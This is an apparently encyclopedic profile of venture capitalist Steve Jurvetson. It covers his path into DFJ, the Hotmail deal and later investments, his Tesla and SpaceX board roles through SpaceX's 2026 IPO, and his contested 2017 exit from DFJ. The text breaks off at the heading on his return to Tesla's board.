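# Steve Jurvetson's career: from Draper Fisher Jurvetson to Future Ventures

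## How did Jurvetson get from engineering into venture capital, and what did he back at DFJ?

Steve Jurvetson (born 1967) is an American venture capitalist. He trained as an electrical engineer at Stanford and spent more than twenty years at Draper Fisher Jurvetson (DFJ), an early-stage investment firm in Menlo Park, California. He left DFJ in November 2017 and then started Future Ventures with Maryanna Saenko, who had worked with him at DFJ. He sat on Tesla's board until 2020 and has been a SpaceX director since 2009. He invested in web email, quantum computers, small satellites and AI chips before any of them was an established business. The public record on Hotmail, the best known of his early deals, is detailed enough to check some of the numbers that investors report about themselves.

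### How a venture fund works

A venture capital firm raises a fund from outside investors, called limited partners, mostly institutions such as pension funds and university endowments. The firm's partners spend that money over several years on stakes in young private companies. Then they wait for a bigger company to buy the startup, or for the startup to sell shares to the public for the first time in an initial public offering (IPO). Usually, the firm charges a yearly fee, the limited partners get their capital back, and the firm's partners keep about a fifth of the profit.

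An investor can lose no more than the price of a stake but can make a hundred times that. Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of ten companies. Six fail, three return their $1 million, and the tenth returns $40 million. The fund ends with $43 million, and the partners who run it keep $6.6 million, a fifth of the $33 million profit. If the tenth company had failed too, the limited partners would have got back $3 million of their $10 million. Tim Draper, DFJ's founder, has said he assumes that 60% of the startups he backs will go out of business and that he makes his money "on a few extraordinary companies", as Marinova reported in *Why VC Tim Draper Keeps Defending Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes* (2018).

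A large early stake often comes with a seat on the company's board. The board can replace the chief executive and has to approve a sale of the company, but from week to week its members mostly give advice. In a 2009 talk to Stanford students, *Innovation in a Disruptive Environment*, Jurvetson called a startup's board member "at best" a mentor, coach and cheerleader, and warned that former executives who expect to run things tend to burn out in the job.

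### From chip design to Draper's firm

Short biographies of Jurvetson are unclear about the order of his jobs and degrees. The one on Edge, a website for essays by scientists and technologists, lists Hewlett-Packard first, then Apple and NeXT, then the consulting firm Bain, and finally Stanford. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Steve Jurvetson* (2016), posted by the Obama administration, leaves Bain out. In the Stanford talk, he gives a different order, which matches the dates he has given elsewhere.

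Jurvetson finished school in Dallas in 1985 and completed his bachelor's degree in electrical engineering at Stanford in two and a half years, probably around the start of 1988. According to Edge, he was first in his class. He spent several summers designing chips at Hewlett-Packard on a work-study scheme, and seven of his designs for communications chips were fabricated. He also did some materials research, imaging gallium arsenide with an electron microscope. He then took a master's in electrical engineering and started a PhD, which he dropped after two quarters.

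Jurvetson turned away from engineering because of what he saw from the bottom of Hewlett-Packard. Managers there seemed to him to have far more influence than engineers, whose products the company might cancel at any moment, but becoming an engineering manager took about twenty years. He saw business school as a shortcut and consulting as a way into business school. He applied to Bain because it was the only consulting firm he had heard of. He worked there from 1990 to 1993, as he told VentureBeat (2014), mostly for technology clients, and then returned to Stanford for an MBA, which those dates would put at 1993 to 1995. During the MBA, he did summer work in product marketing at Apple and at NeXT, the computer company that Steve Jobs started after leaving Apple. Bain was therefore his only long full-time job before venture capital, and the jobs at famous companies that his biographies list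 before and after it were largely student jobs.

Bain had agreed to pay for Jurvetson's MBA if he came back, and returning was his default plan. In his second year, a former Bain colleague at the venture firm Greylock phoned to suggest an interview. Jurvetson applied widely and kept getting turned down. Partners told him that nobody could do the job without ten years of management experience. He answered by listing senior partners at well-known firms who had never had more than a summer job in a company, and none of those firms called back. Draper Associates, where he had sent his résumé without an introduction, hired him.

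Draper had founded that firm in July 1985, according to the Computer History Museum's *Tim Draper*, and John Fisher became a partner in 1991. Some reference works give 1994 as the year Jurvetson arrived, but company filings date his position as managing director (a senior partner who picks investments and shares in their profits) from 1995, and he told VentureBeat that he started in June 1995 as an associate, the junior rank. The 1995 date is therefore fairly secure, but his starting title is less certain, and the filings probably combine his time in the two positions. By his account, the partners promoted him while the Hotmail investment was "playing out" and added his name to the firm's.

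According to Draper's own timeline, on Draper Associates' *Tim Draper* page, he co-founded DFJ in 1995 as a partnership with Fisher and Jurvetson. Jurvetson was a co-founder of that partnership, but not of the firm it grew out of, which was ten years old when he joined.

### Hotmail

Sabeer Bhatia and Jack Smith came to the firm with a plan for web database tools, under the name JavaSoft. More than 20 firms had already turned them down, according to Innovators Under 35's *Steve Jurvetson* (1999), and Outlook India's *Virtual Postbox* describes this as the 26th company Bhatia had visited. The database idea did not impress the partners either. As the two were packing up, someone asked whether they had any other ideas, and Bhatia mentioned free, advertising-funded email that people could read in any web browser. A week and a half later, the firm invested $300,000.

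Jurvetson has said that he saw Hotmail's appeal at once because, as a consultant, he had spent years at clients' offices with no way to reach his own email. But Jurvetson and Draper (1997) admit in *Viral Marketing phenomenon explained* that when they first invested, they could not say with certainty how Hotmail would earn anything from its users.

Holloway and Mukherjee (1999), in the Stanford business school case *Hotmail Corporation*, put Hotmail's first round at just over $300,000, which agrees with the investors' figure. They call the second round contentious. By Jurvetson's account in VentureBeat, DFJ supplied all of the second round, about $700,000, and paid $1 million in total for about 25% of the company. That works out to an average valuation of $4 million.

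Draper proposed ending every message sent from a Hotmail account with "P.S. Get your free email at Hotmail". The idea caused a row because it meant adding an advertisement to people's private emails. Hotmail kept the line without the "P.S." and set it visibly apart from the message.

The line worked because it came from someone the recipient knew. When users wrote to friends and colleagues, those people saw both the offer and that someone they knew was using the service without trouble. Some signed up, and their own messages spread the line further. Jurvetson and Draper noticed that soon after a first user appeared in a university town or in India, sign-ups from that place multiplied. Buttons advertising free email on busy websites brought in few people by comparison, which is decent evidence that knowing the sender mattered more than exposure to the offer. Early on, membership doubled every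 month, a rate that takes a service from a thousand users to a million in ten months.

They concluded from this that if a rival starts later and grows at the same rate, the ratio between the two stays constant but the absolute gap widens every month. By the time the rival reaches one million users, Hotmail has ten million. The arithmetic is correct, but it holds only while there are plenty of people left to recruit and existing users keep using the service. They acknowledge the second condition, writing that fast growth has no value if customers leave. Google launched Gmail in 2004, and it overtook Hotmail within a decade.

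The pair called the method "viral marketing". The Computer History Museum credits Draper with creating it. The phrase is older, and the encyclopedia entry reproduced as Akarinohon's *Tim Draper* traces it to a 1989 issue of the magazine *PC User*. Draper and Jurvetson seem to have come up with the phrase independently and made it famous.

Most of the growth figures agree with other sources, with some rounding in the investors' favour. The article first appeared in May 1997, but the version now in circulation includes events of 1998, so its numbers date from that year. It gives Hotmail over 12 million subscribers in its first year and a half. The service opened on 4 July 1996, so that period ended around New Year 1998, when Microsoft (1997) announced that it had bought the company and counted "more than 9 million" members. A few weeks later, Mother Jones' *Hotmail Corp* (1998) reported that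 it had more than 10 million and was gaining 70,000 a day. At that pace it would have reached 12 million in perhaps another month, or the larger figure may include abandoned accounts. The article also claims 150,000 new subscribers a day, or about a million a week, which matches the rate in Microsoft's *MSN Hotmail, World's Largest E-Mail Provider, Surpasses 30 Million Member Milestone* (1998).

In 2014 Jurvetson said that Hotmail had spent nothing on sales and marketing, but his own article from the 1990s put the spending at just under $500,000 by the time the company had 12 million users. That was still only about four cents a user, and the rival service Juno spent $20 million to get a fraction as many users.

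Hotmail was nearly out of cash by late 1997, according to Holloway and Mukherjee, and was weighing an investment from the venture firm Kleiner Perkins against Microsoft's offer to buy it. Microsoft did not disclose what it paid. Mother Jones estimated $395 million, and Jurvetson has said $400 million. Slashdot's *How Hotmail Changed Microsoft (and Email) Forever* (2017) quotes an Ars Technica article that puts the price at $450 million and calls the deal "all-cash". "All-cash" looks wrong, because Microsoft's *Form S-3* (1998) registers Microsoft shares that Hotmail's former owners received in the merger.

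DFJ's return depended on the value of those shares. Jurvetson told VentureBeat that Hotmail went from $400 million to $1 billion in the year after the sale, because Microsoft's stock rose, and that $1 billion "is what we distributed to our investors". Taken literally, this cannot be right, because DFJ owned about a quarter of the company. Its stake would have been worth about $100 million at the sale and $250 million a year later, the figure his interviewer had in mind. Later funding rounds may have diluted that stake, in which case both numbers are too high.

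The filings can also be used to check the $1 billion figure. Microsoft registered about 5.54 million shares, adjusted for a stock split, for the former owners of Hotmail and of a second company, Flash Communications. The shares were worth about $497 million on 9 October 1998, at $89.82 each, and about $800 million on 12 January 1999, at the $144.56 price in Microsoft's *Prospectus* (1999). Both values include Flash's portion. The total reached $1 billion when the share price passed $180 later in 1999, so Jurvetson's figure is plausible for a distribution somewhat more than a year after the sale. He seems to be describing an in-kind distribution, in which a fund gives its investors shares instead of selling them and paying out cash. Even at the lowest of these values, $1 million became something like $100 million.

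### How DFJ chose, and what else Jurvetson backed

If one deal in ten pays for the rest, a firm should worry more about missing a winner than about backing another loser, and DFJ tried to design its voting accordingly. In the Stanford talk, Jurvetson said the firm did not look for consensus, because ideas that change an industry seldom look good to everyone at first. Each partner scored a proposed deal from 1 to 5, with no 3s allowed. The partners revealed their scores simultaneously so that nobody could follow a senior colleague, and the firm took the average.

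He also said that a couple of enthusiasts could outvote five doubters, but under the averaging rule, two 5s and five 2s come to just under 2.9, which is below the midpoint of the scale. Either the required score was low or the enthusiasts needed another way to win approval. DFJ tried one, a "silver bullet" that let a single partner push through a small investment with little resistance. It also tried requiring three 5s, expecting this to speed things up, but made fewer investments.

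His first successes after Hotmail were in internet software. Yahoo bought Four11, an online directory with its own free email service. He was also the founding venture investor in Interwoven, which made software for managing large websites. It went public in October 1999 at $17 a share, raising $53.6 million, and the British software company Autonomy bought it in 2009 for about $775 million, according to the *Interwoven* page in Bitscale's company directory. Kana, which sold software for answering customers' email, also went public in 1999. It did much worse after the dot-com crash, and a private equity firm bought its business in 2009 for about $40 million. An early investor in Kana could have done well or badly, depending on when it sold its shares.

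The largest figure in his early biographies, $8 billion, calls for the same caution. According to Edge, he led DFJ's investments in Tradex, which made software for online marketplaces, and Cyras, which made optical network equipment. Ariba bought Tradex and Ciena bought Cyras for a combined $8 billion, though later profiles sometimes attribute the whole sum to Cyras. Both buyers paid in their own stock near the top of the market, so the total depends heavily on the date used to value the shares.

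From about 2000 he invested more in hardware and harder science. NeoPhotonics, which made optical components for telecom networks, went public in 2011, and the optics company Lumentum bought it in 2022 for just over $900 million. Planet Labs, which photographs the Earth from fleets of small satellites, went public in 2021. Nervana designed chips for training neural networks, a subject Jurvetson had first studied as an undergraduate in a Stanford psychology department course. Intel bought Nervana in August 2016 for a reported $350 million or more, a quick success for its investors, but stopped developing the Nervana chips in 2020.

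D-Wave, a Canadian builder of quantum computers, is harder to judge. It went public in 2022, so its backers could eventually sell their shares. In 2009, Jurvetson told the Stanford students that, if some physicists' forecasts held, quantum computers would exceed the power of all the classical computers ever built within 10 or 15 years. He added that people disputed whether D-Wave's machines were really quantum computers. By 2024, when the 15 years ended, no quantum computer had reached that power or seemed close to it.

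Other bets from that period faded. Jurvetson was enthusiastic about memory chips made from a molecule resembling chlorophyll, which he thought might one day compete with flash memory, but flash is still the standard. He sat on the board of Synthetic Genomics, the biologist Craig Venter's company, and in 2009 pointed to a deal worth $300 million to $600 million in which Exxon would pay for research into fuel from algae. Exxon withdrew in 2023. DFJ's California office had made about 40 investments in energy and clean technology by 2009, including Tesla. The Department of Commerce biography gives a total of $12 billion for the companies he backed that were acquired, but gives no figure for those that closed, which would be many if Draper's 60% also applied to Jurvetson.

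Jurvetson also missed some successful companies, and told VentureBeat that he regretted not investing in PayPal, which eBay bought for $1.5 billion. DFJ had no stake in ICQ, an Israeli messaging service whose growth curve matched Hotmail's almost exactly. Draper negotiated the 2001 purchase of 28% of Baidu, the Chinese search engine, for $9 million through an affiliated fund, though profiles sometimes credit Jurvetson with the investment.

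Soon after the Hotmail sale, *MIT Technology Review* put Jurvetson on its 1999 list of young innovators, and *Business 2.0* had him on its cover as "The Valley's Sharpest VC". *Forbes* included him in its Midas List of technology investors five times between 2011 and 2016. In 2016 President Obama made him a Presidential Ambassador for Global Entrepreneurship, a role that involved mentoring founders in the United States and abroad.

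### Theranos

Accounts of Jurvetson's career often include Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founder, Elizabeth Holmes, was later convicted of fraud, but Draper was behind DFJ's investment. Marinova reported that he led the seed round with $500,000 from DFJ, and that Holmes had been a childhood friend of his daughter. Axios' *Tim Draper keeps defending Theranos* puts the early investment at $1 million, split between two firms, which matches Marinova's figure if DFJ contributed half. Draper told Axios that Holmes had answered all of the investors' questions to their satisfaction, and that they never had another chance to invest. He was still praising her in 2018, after regulators had charged her.

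Jurvetson was a managing director of the firm and shared in the result of his colleague's deal, but the reporting does not connect him with the decision. DFJ's loss on Theranos was small. The Walton family, which lost $150 million, and Rupert Murdoch, who lost $125 million, had both paid far more to buy in.

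## What was his part in Tesla and SpaceX?

Jurvetson was the DFJ partner who joined the boards of Tesla, which makes electric cars, and SpaceX, which makes rockets and satellites. Elon Musk runs both companies, and they became the most valuable DFJ ever backed. Jurvetson kept both seats when he left the firm in 2017, but was on leave from both boards until 2019.

### Why other investors kept away

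In the 2000s few venture firms would consider a carmaker or a rocket company, largely because such companies needed so much money. SatNews (2009) reported that by June 2009 SpaceX had raised $112 million, most of it from Musk, and had put only one rocket into orbit. DFJ, by contrast, got about a quarter of Hotmail for $1 million. A company with costs as high as SpaceX's has to keep selling new shares, which shrinks the percentage that early investors own.

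Time was also a problem. A venture fund normally has about ten years to return its investors' money, and no American carmaker had gone public since Ford in 1956. Private rocket companies had a worse record. Beal Aerospace closed in 2000, Kistler Aerospace went bankrupt in 2003, and SpaceX's first three launches failed.

Jurvetson said in 2009 that SpaceX was already profitable. According to SatNews, its customers paid 24 months before liftoff, supplying cash that investors would otherwise have had to provide. The arrangement depended on rockets flying roughly on time, but they didn't. SpaceX had four flights scheduled for 2009 but made one, and had seven scheduled for 2010 but made two. One customer, the British satellite operator Avanti, moved its satellite to a European rocket.

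### The Tesla investment and board seat

DFJ probably first invested in Tesla in May 2006, when the company raised $40 million from Musk, Google's founders and several venture firms. It is unclear how much DFJ invested or at what valuation. Its money came from Fund VIII, one of its main early-stage funds, and from a growth fund raised for later-stage companies. Jurvetson had a management role in both, so DFJ and its growth business were barely separate at that time.

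He joined Tesla's board three years later, in June 2009, according to the company's *Preliminary Proxy Statement* (2019). Wikipedia gives the year as 2006, perhaps a confusion with the date of the investment. Tesla's directors served staggered three-year terms at the time, and his last term ended at the 2020 annual meeting, where he did not seek re-election. The pandemic delayed that meeting from July to 22 September, so Wikipedia's December 2020 date for his departure appears to be about three months late.

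### How the funds paid out their Tesla gains

Tesla went public in June 2010 at $17 a share. Early investors had to hold their stock for about six months, under the usual agreement with the banks that ran the sale. On 27 December, the first trading day after that period ended, the DFJ funds disposed of 1,958,038 shares, worth $58.9 million at the reported price of $30.09. Jurvetson had to report this as a director, and FinancialReports' *Tesla, Inc. Director's Dealing 2010* (2010) reproduces his filing.

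This was almost certainly an in-kind distribution, which DFJ also seems to have used for its Hotmail gains, although it looks like an insider selling. The filing marks every line with the code J, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) uses for "other" transactions, rather than S, the code for an ordinary sale. The footnotes that FinancialReports reproduces do not explain the J, so the case for a distribution depends on the numbers.

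Each of the four DFJ entities in the filing gave up three quarters of its holding, to the nearest share. This fits a decision to hand out 75% of each position, since funds selling into the market rarely end up with such exact fractions. Every line also shows the same price, Tesla's last close before Christmas. Sales on the transaction date would have brought in less, because the stock fell about 15% to $25.55, which reduced the value of the shares from $58.9 million to about $50 million by the close.

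A fifth line records 36,997 shares, worth $1.1 million, going to a holder that previously had none, and Jurvetson reported these shares as indirectly his own. This is consistent with a family trust or similar entity receiving his part of the payout, but he could also have shared the entity with other partners. He disclaimed ownership of the funds' shares except for his own financial interest in them, and the limited partners would have received most of the $58.9 million.

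Before the distribution the funds held 2,610,717 shares, a little under 3% of Tesla, and afterwards they held 652,679. Tesla has since split its stock five for one in 2020 and three for one in 2022, so each share has become 15, and the distributed shares would now number about 29.4 million. At $400 each, a price that Tesla's stock exceeded at the end of 2025, they would be worth $11.7 billion. In an in-kind distribution each investor decides when to sell, and that choice mattered far more than the fund's own result. A pension fund that kept its shares for 15 years made about 200 times as much as one that sold in the first week, although the early seller also did well.

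### The SpaceX investment

Jurvetson became a SpaceX director in March 2009, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a draft of the prospectus for its 2026 IPO. Luke Nosek of Founders Fund, the venture firm that had invested before DFJ, had joined the board in July 2008. SpaceX first reached orbit in September 2008 and won a $1.6 billion NASA contract that December. DFJ therefore invested after the two events that did most to keep the company in business, though it was still an early investor.

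By March 2009, SpaceX had raised the first $15 million of a planned $60 million round. In June, SatNews reported that Jurvetson and his partners had agreed to lead the round, which might exceed $60 million and would include Founders Fund. Jurvetson declined to discuss the details. DFJ could have contributed any amount up to most of the total, and the report gave no valuation.

Randy Glein, co-founder of DFJ Growth, also attended SpaceX's board meetings. He was an observer from 2009 and became a director in February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). An observer can normally listen and speak but has no vote. When Jurvetson left DFJ in 2017, he kept his board seat, and Glein continued to attend for DFJ Growth. Since then Jurvetson has sat on the board as an individual, and any gain on DFJ Growth's SpaceX shares goes to a firm he no longer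 works for.

Jurvetson may own very little of SpaceX himself. SpaceX puts his holding at less than 1%, which could still be a large sum, because 1% of its ordinary Class A shares would have been worth over $9 billion at the IPO price. However, its ownership table gives share counts for seven of the nine directors and senior executives, and those seven add up exactly to the total for the whole group on 1 May 2026. That leaves no shares for the other two, Jurvetson and Donald Harrison, a Google executive. The group's total after the IPO is 235,915 shares higher, and the table does not assign the difference to anyone.

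The SEC's definition of ownership covers shares that a person can vote or sell. It would not cover a right to part of the profits from an old DFJ fund that other people now manage. Jurvetson could therefore still make a good deal of money from SpaceX even though the table lists no shares for him.

### The IPO and the merger with xAI

SpaceX went public 17 years after DFJ invested, well beyond the normal life of a venture fund. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) gives the terms as 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, or $75 billion, with trading from 12 June. SpaceX confirmed that the banks then used their option to buy another 83 million shares, which raised the total to about $86 billion. The IPO price valued the company at nearly $1.8 trillion.

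By then SpaceX was also an AI company, having acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. xAI, Musk's AI developer, makes the Grok chatbot and had bought the social network X in March 2025. SpaceX registered for the IPO under the industry code for computer programming and data processing. It estimated the market for its AI business at $26.5 trillion, but $22.7 trillion of that is an outside estimate of the entire digital economy.

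Jurvetson, who had backed Nervana's AI chips a decade earlier, thus became a director of a company that trains large AI models. The full board oversees SpaceX's major risks, and executives manage them day to day. Of the two committees planned for the IPO, one handles audit and the other handles pay and nominations, so neither is dedicated to AI.

Jurvetson is on the audit committee with Glein, who chairs it. The third member is Roelof Botha of the venture firm Sequoia, who joined on 17 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Picks Sequoia's Roelof Botha to Board Days After IPO* (2026). The Next Web's *Sequoia's Roelof Botha joins the SpaceX board, days after the record IPO* lists Jurvetson among the board's nine members at that point. SpaceX paid its outside directors no cash or shares in 2025.

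### Is he independent of Musk?

Before the IPO, SpaceX's board found five of its eight directors independent, including Jurvetson. But a Reuters guide to the board, published by Business Reporter as *IPO-bound SpaceX's board is stacked with Musk empire loyalists*, describes him as a former Tesla director "with longstanding ties to Musk's network". The Next Web counts him among Musk's long-time allies and calls independence on this board "a narrow, legal sort of independence". The Reuters guide wrongly names Harrison, who joined in 2015, as the longest-serving outside director, although Jurvetson had joined almost six years earlier. This error doesn't weaken the case against Jurvetson's independence, because a longer time with Musk is more reason to doubt it.

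The two descriptions are compatible. Nasdaq's rules deal mainly with a director's ties to the company. They exclude recent employees, people who receive large payments from the company, and executives of firms that do a lot of business with it. The board must also consider other relationships that could interfere with a director's judgment, but years of friendship and profitable investment with the chief executive do not automatically disqualify anyone. Jurvetson easily passes the specific tests because he has no job at SpaceX and the company lists no business dealings with him or Future Ventures.

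Courts sometimes consider directors' personal and financial ties to an executive. In 2024 a Delaware judge struck down Musk's 2018 pay package at Tesla, partly because several directors were too close to him. Delaware's supreme court restored the package in 2025. SpaceX is a Texas company, so a SpaceX shareholder would have to make the same argument under Texas law.

Musk's control of SpaceX may matter more than how close any director is to him. His Class B shares carry ten votes each. SpaceX put his voting power at 85.1% before the IPO and 84.4% after it, counting options he could soon exercise. Class B holders alone elect just over half of the board. Jurvetson holds one of the other seats, which all shareholders vote on, but Musk has enough votes to decide those too. He can also remove Jurvetson in writing, without giving a reason or calling a meeting.

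SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk as chief executive, as the board can at most companies. That takes a majority of the Class B votes, and Musk has over 90% of them. In January 2026, when Jurvetson was already a director, the board granted Musk a billion restricted Class B shares. They vest only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and establishes a Mars colony of at least a million people, but Musk can vote them in the meantime. Together with a similar grant in March, tied partly to data centres in space, these shares carry about a fifth of all the votes in the company, though Musk would have had a large majority without them.

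Jurvetson's best chance to use his independence is on the audit committee. Because Musk controls SpaceX, Nasdaq exempts it from having a mostly independent board or a fully independent pay committee, but the exemption does not cover the audit committee. That committee oversees the company's accounts, works with its outside auditor and can hire its own advisers. Under a policy SpaceX planned to adopt with the IPO, it also approves or rejects most deals worth more than $120,000 between the company and its directors, executives or large shareholders. A member with an interest in a deal cannot vote on it.

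Those deals can be enormous. An xAI subsidiary has committed to pay about $20.2 billion under three contracts to lease computing equipment from Valor, the investment firm of Antonio Gracias, another SpaceX director. xAI also bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025. These arrangements predate the policy, so the committee could influence only new deals and changes to old ones. If Jurvetson and his colleagues refused one, Musk could replace them, but only with other independent directors, and the dispute would probably become public. That gives the committee some power to delay a bad deal or improve its terms, as long as its members are willing to displease Musk.

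In its charter, SpaceX gives up any claim to business opportunities that its directors come across, unless someone offers them to a director solely because of their role at SpaceX. Jurvetson can therefore back a space or AI startup through Future Ventures without first offering the deal to SpaceX.

A larger conflict of interest came up in the autumn of 2026, when SpaceX and Tesla each formed a special committee of directors to consider merging the two companies (Moon, *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger*, 2026). Botha and Glein are guiding the talks for SpaceX, according to unnamed sources in TMTPost's *SpaceX和特斯拉委派五名董事负责合并谈判*. Jurvetson is the only member of the audit committee not guiding them. His 11 years on Tesla's board would be an obvious reason to leave him out, but the report gives no reason.

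Harrison gave notice on 4 November that he was leaving the board, and Nieuws.nl's *SpaceX-bestuurslid vertrekt na Amerikaanse midterms* (2026) reported that he was not leaving over a disagreement. On 3 December the two companies had still not settled the terms of a merger, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026).

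## Why did he leave DFJ in 2017, and what happened to his board seats?

Jurvetson left DFJ on 13 November 2017, while an outside lawyer hired by the firm was still investigating allegations about his conduct. He denied the allegations. DFJ never published the lawyer's findings, and neither side has given a full account, so the reasons for his departure are only partly known. DFJ gave most of his startup board seats to other people, but he kept his seats at Tesla and SpaceX.

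### The investigation

In the summer of 2017 two other venture capitalists, Justin Caldbeck of Binary Capital and Dave McClure of 500 Startups, left their firms after women publicly accused them of sexual harassment. Both men apologised. Reporters then began calling DFJ to ask about Jurvetson, according to Axios' *What we know about Steve Jurvetson's resignation* (2017). DFJ had received no complaints about him from inside or outside the firm at that point, but it hired an attorney, who interviewed staff and had full access to the firm's emails.

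The matter became public in October. On October 23, Keri Kukral, the founder of a science media company, wrote on Facebook that women approached by DFJ's founding partners "should be careful" and that "predatory behavior is rampant". Xconomy's *DFJ Co-Founder Jurvetson Exits Firm Amid Harassment Charges* (2017) pointed out that she did not name Jurvetson. She said that she had experienced some of what she described, that she was not seeking investment, and that her own situation was not a professional one.

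The next day the technology publication The Information reported that DFJ was investigating Jurvetson. DFJ confirmed the investigation on 25 October, according to CNN (2017). DFJ's spokeswoman said that the firm had learned of "indirect and second-hand allegations" about him earlier in the summer and had immediately opened an independent investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Venture capital firm DFJ investigating the conduct of founding partner Steve Jurvetson* (2017). She did not answer a question about what the allegations were, but said that DFJ had never received a complaint about any partner's professional conduct. That statement covers only complaints made to the firm about behaviour at work, so it does not show whether the second-hand allegations were true.

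The investigation almost certainly began before Kukral's post, although Xconomy, citing the news site Recode, reported that it began afterward. DFJ said it began in the summer, and Kukral wrote that it had started before she posted. In mid-November, Jurvetson called it a "three-month investigation", which suggests it began in August.

### The exit

Jurvetson worked as a full partner until a few days before he left. On 9 November, he told a space conference in Seattle that SpaceX was DFJ's largest investment by dollars put in, SpaceNews reported. According to Axios, he then learned that further allegations were about to become public, and he and the firm agreed over the weekend that he would leave. DFJ told its limited partners on the morning of Monday 13 November. It was due to hold its annual meeting with them the next day, which may explain the hurry. The further allegations had not appeared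 when Axios published its account on Tuesday.

DFJ announced that Jurvetson was leaving "by mutual agreement" and gave no reason. He wrote on Twitter that he would focus on "personal matters", including legal action against people "whose false statements have defamed me".

The most specific claim about the investigation came from Recode's unnamed sources, who said it had "uncovered behaviors by Jurvetson that were unacceptable" and that these involved "a negative tone toward women entrepreneurs" (quoted in Vanian, 2017, *Tesla, SpaceX Director Steve Jurvetson Leaves VC Firm Amid Sex Harassment Allegations*). The quoted claim describes no incident, so an outsider cannot judge how serious the behaviour was or how much it contributed to his leaving. A negative tone is also a different charge from the sexual harassment in the headlines. Axios reported that the other partners still knew of no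 allegations beyond the Facebook post at the end of the previous week. Both reports could be right if people the attorney interviewed mentioned his tone and the partners did not consider that an allegation.

Jurvetson replied on Facebook on 14 November, and the Wall Street Journal reported the next day that he had fired back at DFJ. He denied any "sexual predation" or "workplace harassment" and wrote that "no such allegations are true", according to CBS News' *Tesla Board Member Denies Harassment Claims*. He wrote that he had left because of "interpersonal dynamics with my partners" and stress. He said the investigation began with "unsubstantiated rumors" and split the partners into factions that stopped talking freely and deferred to lawyers. He also said that the investigation had not finished, and that he would welcome the results. GeekWire likewise reported that it was continuing when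 he left.

On the Monday he had not mentioned a falling-out with his partners, but the two statements are compatible, and both connect his departure to the allegations. By his own account, the investigation wrecked his working relationship with his partners, so the allegations would have contributed to his leaving DFJ even if they were all false.

### Defences, findings and the lawsuit

According to Xconomy's summary of Recode's reporting, several women publicly defended Jurvetson, but the summary names only Heidi Roizen, a partner at DFJ. In her blog post, Roizen mostly defended the firm. She called the accusation of a predatory culture "patently wrong", but also wrote that DFJ had heard allegations of misconduct about "one (and only one)" of its partners. In an interview with Marinova (2018), *DFJ Partner Heidi Roizen*, she said that she stood by the post and that she had been defending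 DFJ.

Roizen also said in that interview that DFJ had not published the findings and would not. She argued that women who speak to an investigator gain no money and risk ostracism and abuse on social media, so a promise of confidentiality makes it easier for them to come forward. This is a good reason to withhold names and testimony, but a weaker one to withhold a one-sentence conclusion. Publishing a conclusion, however, might have exposed DFJ to the kind of lawsuit Jurvetson had threatened.

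She did disclose that the investigation had found no rampant predatory behaviour among the partners. That finding addresses Kukral's charge against the firm as a whole, but it doesn't show what the attorney concluded about Jurvetson, whose case Roizen declined to discuss. DFJ also added a way to report violations on its website and used outside investigators to assess the reports.

Six months after Jurvetson promised legal action, Bloomberg reporters could find no defamation suit by him in state or federal court, or in the county courts of Northern California, according to Bloomberg News' *Musk keeping board buddy in limbo shows Tesla's governance gap* (2018). There seems to be no report of one since. The lack of a suit is weak evidence about the allegations. An innocent person might well decide not to sue, because an American public figure who sues for defamation has to show that the speaker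 knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, and the defendant's lawyers can demand documents and sworn testimony.

### The startup boards

When a venture firm gets a startup board seat with its investment, the seat usually belongs to the firm by contract, so the firm tends to keep it when a partner leaves. Besides Tesla and SpaceX, Jurvetson was on the boards of D-Wave, Planet Labs, Synthetic Genomics, the AI chip designer Mythic, and Memphis Meats, which grew meat from animal cells. The day after he left, DFJ had no plan for these seats. Bloomberg reported that by May 2018 DFJ had named new directors at all of them except D-Wave.

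D-Wave kept Jurvetson as an independent director, even though DFJ had the right to nominate its own representative. The company's chairman, V. Paul Lee, told Bloomberg that Jurvetson had been "a fantastic board member". This was probably the clearest public endorsement he received from a company he had backed, since Lee spoke on the record and D-Wave could easily have replaced Jurvetson.

DFJ had no such control over the Tesla seat. Tesla's shareholders elect its directors, and by May 2018 DFJ no longer owned any Tesla stock. Jurvetson himself held more than 104,000 shares, then worth about $29.6 million.

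### Leave from Tesla and SpaceX

On the day Jurvetson left DFJ, SpaceX spokesman John Taylor told SpaceNews that he was on leave from the SpaceX and Tesla boards "pending resolution of these allegations". A Tesla spokesperson used the same words. Neither company explained what would count as a resolution. No obvious event could end the leave, because DFJ kept its findings private, Jurvetson filed no suit, and Tesla would not tell Bloomberg whether it was running its own inquiry.

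In the spring of 2018, CtW Investment Group, an activist firm affiliated with union pension funds, criticized the arrangement. Shareholders could not vote on Jurvetson that year because his term ran until 2020, so CtW urged them to reject the three directors who were up for re-election. CtW blamed one of them, lead independent director Antonio Gracias, for letting Jurvetson take leave instead of insisting that he resign. It called this "an extraordinary unwillingness to accept the need for change". Glass Lewis, which advises big investors on how to vote, also recommended rejecting the three, citing the "fairly extraordinary length" of Jurvetson's absence. Shareholders re-elected all three in June.

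Charles Elson, a corporate governance specialist at the University of Delaware, told Bloomberg that Jurvetson's leave left a gap on the board at an important time, and that a director who cannot do the job should resign. Later events supported his point about timing. While Jurvetson was away, Tesla's board approved Musk's disputed 2018 pay package, Musk announced on Twitter that he might take the company private, and the SEC sued him over the announcement and then settled. Tesla could fairly say that it had eight other directors, and that suspending a man whom nobody had publicly accused by name was less drastic than dismissing him. Those are strong arguments for a leave of a few weeks, but after six months Tesla also needed to give some sign that it was trying to find out what had happened.

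Jurvetson stayed close to Musk in the meantime. Within days of leaving DFJ, he was at Tesla's unveiling of its electric truck and new Roadster, and in February 2018 he attended the first launch of SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket.

### The return to Tesla's board

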